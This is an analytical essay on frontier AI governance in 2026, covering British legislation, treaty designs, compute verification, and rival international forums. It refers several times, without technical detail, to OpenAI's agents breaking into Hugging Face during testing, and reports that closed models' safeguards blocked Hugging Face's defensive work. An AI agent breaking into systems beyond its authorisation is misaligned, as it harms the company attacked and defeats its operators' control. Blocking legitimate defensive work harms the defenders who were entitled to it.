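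Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, then argued that a new law was unnecessary because British copyright rules already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer interviewed in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), called the copyright claim an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but is probably not committing a crime. Copyright rules on training in Britain also do little about the main risk, since companies develop most frontier models abroad.

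Narayan sounded more willing to act on 12 October, when he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan 2026, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

A committee of MPs has since set out what a law should contain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee praises the AI Security Institute but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator. The regulator would be able to pause dangerous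 training and block deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Burnham did not commit to such a bill when he spoke to MPs on 30 November. He said AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, both of which remain voluntary. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That bill mostly regulates the potential victims of AI-assisted attacks, whereas the committee wants duties on developers.

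As of early December 2026, Britain has no frontier AI law and the government has not introduced a bill for one. Burnham hopes for an international agreement on AI safety in November 2027. If ministers wait for that agreement before legislating at home, that will be a much clearer case of a voluntary agreement delaying a law than Seoul was.

### Would an early law have fixed the wrong rules?

Sunak asked in 2023 how a government could "write laws that make sense for something that we don't yet fully understand". Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047. According to the California State Assembly committee, he argued that regulation should be based on evidence about how AI's capabilities are developing and has to keep pace with them.

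Those who warned that some rules would age badly were right. In 2023 a threshold of 10^25 operations covered only a handful of models, and training compute looked like a reasonable way to identify the dangerous ones. But according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, below the American thresholds. New York dropped compute as its test for a large developer before its law took effect. Many early proposals also focused on what companies release to the public, but the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

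But waiting still left legislators with flawed rules. California enacted SB 53 almost two years after Bletchley, yet the law used a threshold of 10^26 operations and did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. That gap became obvious only when the attack happened with the law already in force. Legislators can learn from such failures, which is an argument for starting earlier with rules that are easy to amend.

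The basic duties have lasted better than the numbers. Labour's abandoned bill would have given the institute a legal role in testing models, and the MPs' committee was still asking for statutory access in November 2026. New York dropped independent audits from its law, but the main federal bill in Congress would require them. If Britain had passed a law in 2024, it might well have defined frontier AI poorly, but the power to test models would still be useful.

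Legislators can put the lasting duties in a statute and let a regulator set the numbers. One option Ritchie and colleagues suggest is a threshold that rises with the largest training run, covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much computation. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the law would cover models above 5 × 10^25. The law would still miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below the threshold, so the regulator would need the power to add models based on their capabilities.

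The government's other argument, that it can regulate quickly once something goes wrong, is hard to believe. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That is a gap of about 18 months, even though the law is fairly light and legislators had a Californian model to copy.

### How could a law build on an international agreement?

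The simplest approach is to make an existing pledge compulsory. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, proposes that Britain enforce the Seoul principles and require testing before deployment. Most frontier companies have accepted these principles, so they would struggle to call the duties unreasonable. A statute would also bind companies that never signed. Parliament would have to replace phrases such as "as appropriate" with requirements a court could apply, and cover foreign models sold in Britain.

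It would also have to choose a regulator. The AI Security Institute has the expertise, but companies may be less open with it if it can also punish them. That is a good reason to create the separate regulator that the MPs' committee wants, provided the regulator can use the institute's findings.

A statute could instead recognise an international standard. SB 53 goes a small way towards this by requiring developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, but a developer can comply by honestly describing how little it has incorporated. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California also reviews its definitions every year with federal and international usage in mind. The EU's planned system is stronger because a developer that met a formal standard would be presumed to conform with the law.

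For frontier AI, agreeing on a standard with measurable limits is the difficult part. At Seoul, governments planned to produce shared risk thresholds, but they did not do so, though the OECD has surveyed experts and consulted the public about them (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. These will help only if two competent testers using them would usually reach the same result.

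Legislators would then have to decide what happens when the standard changes. If a statute adopts the version in force on a particular date, it will become outdated. If it adopts every later version automatically, an international committee that may include company representatives can in effect change national law. A sensible compromise is for a national regulator to review each new version and adopt it unless it has good reason to refuse.

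Governments could also recognise each other's assessments. If the AI Security Institute tested a model for its ability to help build biological weapons, the EU's AI Office, which is short of evaluators, could accept the results instead of repeating the tests. It could still make its own decision about the model, because governments can agree on what a model can do and disagree about how much risk to tolerate. This is more realistic than expecting one government to accept another's approval of a model.

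Even for this limited form of recognition, the AI Office would need the full results and proof that the company was selling the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, in Europe. The two governments would need an agreement on confidential information and comparable testing methods. Each would also need the right to run its own tests if it suspected the other had missed something.

The institute is well placed to provide such assessments. Narayan says it has more than a hundred technical experts, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. But the institute can test only the models companies choose to give it, so a foreign regulator could not count on getting an assessment if a company refused. Britain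 would need to pass the kind of testing law it postponed in 2025 before other countries could depend on the institute's assessments.

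## What would a treaty add, and what would it take to get one?

Even if Britain gave the AI Security Institute a legal right to test every model sold in the country, the institute could not inspect a data centre in Texas or Shenzhen without the consent of the American or Chinese government. Governments usually give that kind of consent through a treaty, in return for similar access. A treaty can also commit them to common standards and to reporting serious incidents to each other. But treaties normally put duties on states, not companies, so a treaty on frontier AI would still need national laws to carry it out.

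### How does a treaty become binding?

After negotiators agree on a text, governments sign it to show that they support it and may join later. In the meantime, they must not deliberately undermine the treaty's purpose, but they don't have to carry out its duties. Those duties bind a government only once it has ratified the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and the treaty has entered into force, which usually takes a minimum number of ratifications. Many countries then have to change their own laws before a court or regulator can apply the new rules.

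The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has been going through these stages for seven years. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Work on the convention began in 2019, according to the Council, and it opened for signature in September 2024. eucrim's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reports that sixteen countries and the EU signed in the first year. Four more countries have signed since.

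Only the EU has ratified the convention, completing the process on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last required ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, it would enter into force on 1 May.

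The United States signed on the first day, but signing has not given its developers any new duties. A president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting approve it, so Democratic votes alone would not be enough. Presidents can make some international agreements without the Senate, but a later president can usually drop those more easily.

### What does the Council of Europe's convention require?

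The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires governments to make sure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures on transparency, accountability, discrimination and privacy. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority. Governments must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, including tests before a system's first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether to ban certain uses.

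These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government can apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, so ratification probably gave developers in Europe few or no new duties.

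The convention does little about frontier risk, partly because its scope is limited. It doesn't cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The attack on Hugging Face might fall within that exception, since OpenAI's agents broke into a working company, but someone would have to show how the testing could interfere with one of those three. The convention also has no compute threshold or list of dangerous capabilities.

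Enforcement is also light. Governments report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each country sets up its own independent oversight body, and there are no international inspectors. Countries settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and can leave with a little over three months' notice.

One provision could still help with incidents like the Hugging Face attack. It requires governments to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. The research exemption does not remove this duty, but each government would decide what was appropriate to share.

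The negotiators called the convention a "framework" because states can add more specific agreements later, so a frontier AI protocol is possible in principle. But the convention would be an awkward place for one because China took no part in drafting it, and countries that didn't take part can join only if every existing party agrees to invite them.

### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

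Belfield has made a much more demanding proposal with two parts that support each other. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance, and help more countries do frontier research and share its benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to accept the agency's inspections.

The agency would grow out of the AI safety institutes and the summits. Its staff could begin by checking whether companies had published the documents they promised, and later try monitoring data centres remotely. Inspections would come last, and only at the largest sites. Belfield wants the agency to monitor companies and facilities, whereas Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify each country's regulatory system, much as the UN's civil aviation organisation does. Certifying countries requires less access to company secrets, but it depends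 more on national regulators being honest and competent.

Under the chip agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. They would first give each chip an identity number and record its movements in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Random audits would check the records. A country that lost access to chips could regain it by complying. Belfield argues that the threat of losing access would work because chips become outdated within a few years or even months, so no country can rely on a stockpile. The agreement would burden ordinary industry little, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is this advanced.

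The penalty could deter a country from attracting developers with weak rules. It would work much less well against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. Other members could in theory withhold manufacturing equipment or finished chips from American companies, but it's hard to imagine US allies doing so. China is trying to make its own chips, which would weaken the penalty there too. The agreement would therefore constrain chip importers more than the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

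### The September 2026 call and Canada's board

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a short statement with colleagues from 18 other countries and the European Commission. The text (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) remained open to more signatures. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

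The leaders want companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

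The statement is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The statement also directs its demand for mandatory tests at companies, although only governments can make a test mandatory. The signatories could do that now under their own laws, without waiting for the UN. The day after the statement appeared, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

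Separately, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body in mid-September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His model is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes non-binding recommendations to countries. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the AI board would evaluate models before release. This would go further than the financial board, which doesn't approve banks' products. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for something to be set up "very quickly" but did not confirm that it would happen, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

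| | Whom it binds | What someone checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, once it enters into force | Governments' reports; national bodies oversee compliance | Discussion between governments; remedies in national law |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Member states, and companies through national law | Safety standards, large data centres and movements of advanced chips | No imports of advanced chips until the country complies |
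| September 2026 call | Nobody | Nothing yet; the signatories want independent tests and international verification | Nothing |
| Canada's board | Undecided | Models before release | Undecided; the Financial Stability Board relies on persuasion and national regulators |

Canada's board could start soonest, because governments can create an advisory body without ratifying anything. But if a developer refused to submit a model, the board would need a national regulator to compel it, and the developer's home government might not cooperate.

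### What could inspectors verify?

Inspectors would have to account for the work done in known data centres and confirm that no country was hiding others, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Large sites are hard to hide because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites evidence that outsiders can detect a site with the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. The figure comes from one analysis, which doesn't establish how small a site would have to be to escape detection.

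If each chip carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need roughly 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in American laws. Finishing such a run in a month would take about ten times as many chips, which would be easier to detect. But a 10,000-chip site could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about a month, so a treaty with a lower threshold would need better detection.

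Inside a known data centre, inspectors would want to compare the work the operator declares with what its chips do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic that enters and leaves the site as a series of hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data. If inspectors later asked about a period, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the codes. The inspectors would not have to trust the operator's chips. Other researchers propose using security features built into the chips, or sensors that measure power use.

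In-person inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but they take a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a study that found that the most rigorous audits, which include short-notice visits and tests for active deception, are not yet feasible. Trade secrets could be as great an obstacle as technology. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s to protect their trade secrets, and suggests that AI inspectors could check only a random sample of chips or racks for tampering.

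Test results are harder to verify than chips, though inspectors could confirm that a developer ran an agreed test on a particular model and reported the score accurately. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists the completion of safety tests and the compute used in training among the things an international regime could certify. But certifying that a model had completed its tests would not show that it was safe, because nobody yet knows how to test for every dangerous ability or predict how a model will behave in all circumstances.

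Nuclear inspectors can judge whether a missing quantity of plutonium matters because the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities have no equivalent, and nobody can say how many operations are enough for a dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes checking for large training runs as a stand-in for dangerous development. More efficient training would weaken a treaty as it weakens statutes, because inspectors could verify every declared run correctly and still miss a dangerous model trained with less compute.

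### Does the nuclear comparison hold up?

The nuclear system took decades to build. States founded the IAEA in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and its early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA didn't have a model agreement for these inspections until the early 1970s. The agency now has 178 member states, equivalent to 92% of the UN's membership, according to Belfield.

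Belfield considers the system a success, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today although many more could build them. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme, as well as inspections, help to explain why the number isn't higher. Inspections have sometimes failed. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions to protect itself or an ally.

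A bigger problem for the comparison is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and made inspections compulsory only for the others. A frontier AI treaty on the same terms would exempt the United States and China, where many of the leading developers are, and subject almost every other country to inspections.

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent, because each inspected the other. The Soviet government resisted on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed inspectors in. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they had to distinguish the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed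 and which looked the same from outside. The missiles had different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with physical measurements. There is no comparable measurement that both governments would accept for distinguishing two AI models running on identical chips.

How the United States and China would check each other is still largely unresolved. *How to Catch a GPU* does not address that question or specify how countries should respond to a violation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that many researchers oppose copying any single institution, and such difficulties may be why. Several would combine functions from different institutions, such as the IAEA's inspections and the scientific reviews of the UN's climate panel.

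### What made the Montreal Protocol work?

The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent. It added cuts in specific chemicals to the general ozone convention of 1985. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Every UN member state has since joined.

The Montreal Protocol could enter into force with 11 ratifications, provided that those parties accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. This ensured that the first members included the countries causing most of the damage. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out would lose customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund paid many of their costs.

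The Protocol also became stricter quickly. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, CFCs, by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They could do this because a two-thirds majority can tighten the cuts for chemicals already in the treaty, and the decision binds every member without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that countries ratify.

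| | Nuclear inspections | Montreal Protocol | A frontier AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can measure | Quantities of uranium and plutonium | Production and trade in the chemicals, and their concentration in the air | Chips, electricity and the size of training runs, but not danger itself |
| Why countries join | Security, and access to civilian nuclear technology | Protection from ultraviolet radiation, access to trade, and funding | Safety, and possibly access to advanced chips |
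| Hardest countries to bind | Nuclear powers | Developing countries that relied on the chemicals | The countries with leading developers |
| How the rules change | States negotiate wider inspections and must consent to them | A two-thirds majority can tighten existing cuts | Negotiators would have to decide |

The comparison with AI has limits. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for CFCs, so a ban did not threaten their whole business, but AI developers have no substitute for frontier models. Scientists can also detect CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. No global monitoring network would detect a model trained in secret.

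The Protocol's voting and trade rules are still worth borrowing, because they don't depend on chemistry. An AI treaty could enter into force once it covered, say, two-thirds of the world's advanced computing power, regardless of how many countries had joined.

### Wide membership, strict duties or real compliance?

Negotiators find it hard to get wide membership, strict duties and real compliance in the same treaty. If they want everyone to join, reluctant governments can insist on weaker duties, and some will stay out if the duties remain strict. Negotiators can sometimes get wide membership and strict duties on paper, but then governments may join without intending to comply.

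The existing efforts on AI show how hard this is. Twenty countries quickly joined the September call, which imposes no binding duties. The Council of Europe's convention requires fairly little of its members and still needs four more ratifications. Belfield's plan has strict duties and a real penalty, but no government has adopted it.

The number of members matters less for a frontier AI treaty than it did for the ozone layer, because few companies build the models. A treaty between the United States and China alone would cover most of those companies. The countries that signed the September call are home to far fewer, although the European Commission has powers over models sold in the EU. Of the five countries that Belfield considers essential to the chip supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), only the Netherlands was an original signatory.

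Giving countries different duties would ease the trade-off, as it did in the Montreal Protocol. A country without a frontier developer might only have to register large data centres and help investigate incidents, while one with several would have to accept inspections and require tests before release. Smaller countries would want something in return, such as access to models, computing power or the results of safety tests. Belfield's agency would provide some of this, but richer members would have to pay for it.

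### Would a treaty be too slow, or too easy to break?

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer hacking, and threaten executives with prison. The Council of Europe's record supports his complaint about speed. But governments can enforce current law while they negotiate a treaty. Uuk notes that the November open letter calling for full enforcement of the AI Act also asks EU leaders to back Canada's board.

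A small first group could move faster. The Montreal Protocol came only two years after the general ozone convention, and Belfield's chip agreement would need just a handful of countries, all American partners. But China would probably stay outside. Belfield argues that the agreement would be less hostile than the current export controls because it would offer a way to regain access to chips. Chinese officials may not see it that way. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a Chinese-led programme, criticises export controls for damaging cooperation and calls for a system centred on the UN. A small group could build the inspection methods, but it would not remove the fear of losing a race to China.

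The objection that countries would break a treaty is stronger. A government might conclude that a decisive lead in AI was worth any penalty, and a treaty can't physically stop it. Trade measures would make cheating more expensive, particularly for countries that import chips. For the United States and China, the main deterrent would be the risk that the other would find out and stop complying too. That risk deters cheating only if inspections detect a violation before it produces a large advantage, so the speed of detection could matter more than the size of the penalty.

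The Council of Europe's convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both let members withdraw on about three months' notice. Building a nuclear arsenal takes years, but a developer with 100,000 H100s could carry out 10^26 operations in about a month. A frontier AI treaty would therefore need a longer notice period, or a rule that inspections continue for some time after a country leaves.

A treaty also has to be updated as models change. Under the Council of Europe's convention, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one government could block a change for years. The Montreal Protocol's method would suit compute thresholds and lists of required tests much better. Governments would ratify the basic duties once, and a qualified majority could then update the thresholds and lists.

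The Senate might object to a treaty that let other countries change America's duties. The Montreal Protocol's original voting rules would partly address this, because the majority also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. A similar rule based on computing power would make it hard for other countries to outvote the United States on AI, but it might also let the United States block a stricter threshold that almost everyone else wanted.

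## Who sets the agenda when several large jurisdictions act at once?

Voting rules matter only when governments are negotiating the same text, and in the second half of 2026 they were not. The UN held a dialogue in Geneva, China launched its own AI organisation, and the American and Chinese presidents met twice. France gathered governments and companies in Paris, while the EU and Britain each began to promote an international pact. Some of the same people took part in several of these efforts, but nobody was in charge of them all.

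At each AI summit, the host largely decides which questions come up, who attends and what text they negotiate. When several forums compete, the host also has to give other governments a reason to attend and to take the result seriously.

### What gives a government influence over the agenda?

The most direct source of influence is authority over the leading developers. A government that can make them change their tests or delay a release has something to offer in a negotiation. The United States has more of this authority than any other country, but that authority covers less of the world's AI use than it did. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, American models' share of the text processed fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year as cheaper Chinese models spread (García Herrero, 2026, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly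 relevant N-2 problem*). OpenRouter is only one service, and American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

A large market lets a government set conditions for selling there, as the EU does with the AI Act. This gives it influence over companies but less over other governments, because American and Chinese officials don't need European permission to decide what their developers may do at home.

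Control of chips lets a government influence developers in other countries. The best Nvidia AI chip available to Chinese companies is the second-tier H200, which they need a licence to buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese customers. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. If they succeed, the US will be less able to gain cooperation by controlling chips.

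China can apply similar pressure through rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. It restricted exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* reports that the two governments were still discussing supplies in September 2026.

Finally, a government or organisation can convene others. It doesn't need a frontier developer or a chip industry to do this, but guests can attend without signing anything.

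| | Authority over leading developers | Market | Chips | Ability to convene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are American | Large | High: it licenses exports of the best AI chips | High, but the Trump administration rejects global rules |
| China | High over its own developers, which are somewhat behind | Large | Low for the best chips, but it can restrict rare earths | Growing: it has launched a 29-country AI organisation |
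| European Union | Low: Mistral is the best-known developer | Large, with a frontier AI law | Some: the Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's advanced chipmaking machines | Moderate: its own governments have to agree first |
| United Kingdom | Some: Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent | Medium | Low | High in 2027, when it leads the G20 |
| United Nations | None | None | None | Very high: it can invite every state |

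The table's ratings are judgements, but they show a mismatch between willingness to discuss global rules and power over developers. The UN can raise a subject in front of every government but has no power over any developer. The United States has the most power over developers, but its current government doesn't want to discuss global rules. France, Britain and the EU fall somewhere in between, so they have to persuade one or both of the leading powers, or go ahead without them.

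### Geneva and China's rival organisation

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states were entitled to take part. The Assembly asked for discussion and a summary by the co-chairs rather than negotiated rules, and it excluded military AI from the mandate.

At the meeting, Swiss minister Albert Rösti asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). In UN language, the term means that companies, researchers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. There is a good case for this, since companies know the most about their own models. But the government of a country with no frontier developer could reasonably object to a company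 having equal influence.

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization the same month. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that it includes 29 countries but no major Western democracies. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. García Herrero thinks China also has a commercial motive, because countries that join may adopt Chinese open-source models, particularly if American developers slow down.

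The organisation has already helped bring China's preferred subject to other forums. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned at a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls and of rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. Pakistan has its own reasons to want access to chips, so China may not have needed to ask it to raise the matter.

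The executives who spoke at the Security Council wanted a different agenda. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reports.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked, was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling AI. His team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to an open Chinese model. Speakers at one meeting had thus argued for incident alerts, wider access and open models, but nobody had the job of combining their arguments into a text. The United States or China could also have vetoed any resolution.

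### The US-China incident channel

The two countries with the most influence were meanwhile talking privately. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York that week, and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI. (American and Chinese officials had in fact held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, so it was presumably the first under the new arrangement.)

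President Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi said that humans should always control AI. Two days later, according to ABC News, both governments issued statements announcing a channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue in November. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details.

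Roytburg sees some inconsistency between Trump's public position and his officials' private diplomacy, but the two are easier to reconcile than they look, because a notification channel restricts neither country's developers. The Trump administration seems willing to discuss managing a crisis but not to accept rules on how companies build AI.

The governments did not specify which incidents would require a notice. Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company's server and did no damage, the break-in would require a notice under Triolo's suggestion but probably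 not under Chan's.

Neither test would help a third country, because the American and Chinese governments designed the channel for each other. If the same agent broke into a server in Germany, whichever government found out first would have no duty under the channel to tell German officials, though it might do so anyway.

### The Paris Call

President Macron convened about 50 people in Paris and by video on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain, along with Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The list does not include China. Executives from seven companies also took part, including Altman, Amodei and Mistral's Arthur Mensch.

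The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. Four of the ten governments at the meeting, the United States, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, are not on it, though more companies signed than attended. The list is shorter than Macron implied when he wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

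Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as a backer, but the Canadian list does not include it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges and stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign either.

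The Paris Call covers much of what governments planned at Seoul and then dropped. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They want to use the network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to make results comparable.

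According to ABC Color, the other commitments say developers are to report publicly on their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and have a way to shut them down. The signatories are to improve early warnings and incident reports, and consider an international mechanism for both. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

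The signatories promise "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise is strict only where such standards exist. For a model sold in France, this points to the AI Act, but the United States has no federal frontier standard that would apply to a model OpenAI or Anthropic uses only there.

Libnanews reports that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable and no penalties. The lack of a timetable may matter more. The Seoul summit set no penalties either, but its deadline got several companies to publish their frameworks. Without a deadline, nobody can tell whether the Paris signatories are late. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow up.

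The French and Canadian governments also published slightly different English versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits verification. The difference could be an editing slip, but verification is among the hardest subjects to agree on. A permanent secretariat would at least have kept one official text.

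The Paris Call credits earlier work, including the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting in June and the Security Council session. It doesn't mention the statement from France's own AI summit in 2025 or the New Delhi Declaration, which said little about frontier risk. Governments had put frontier risk back on an international agenda without waiting for the next summit in the series.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

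Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The other leaders at the summit had no part in the agreement.

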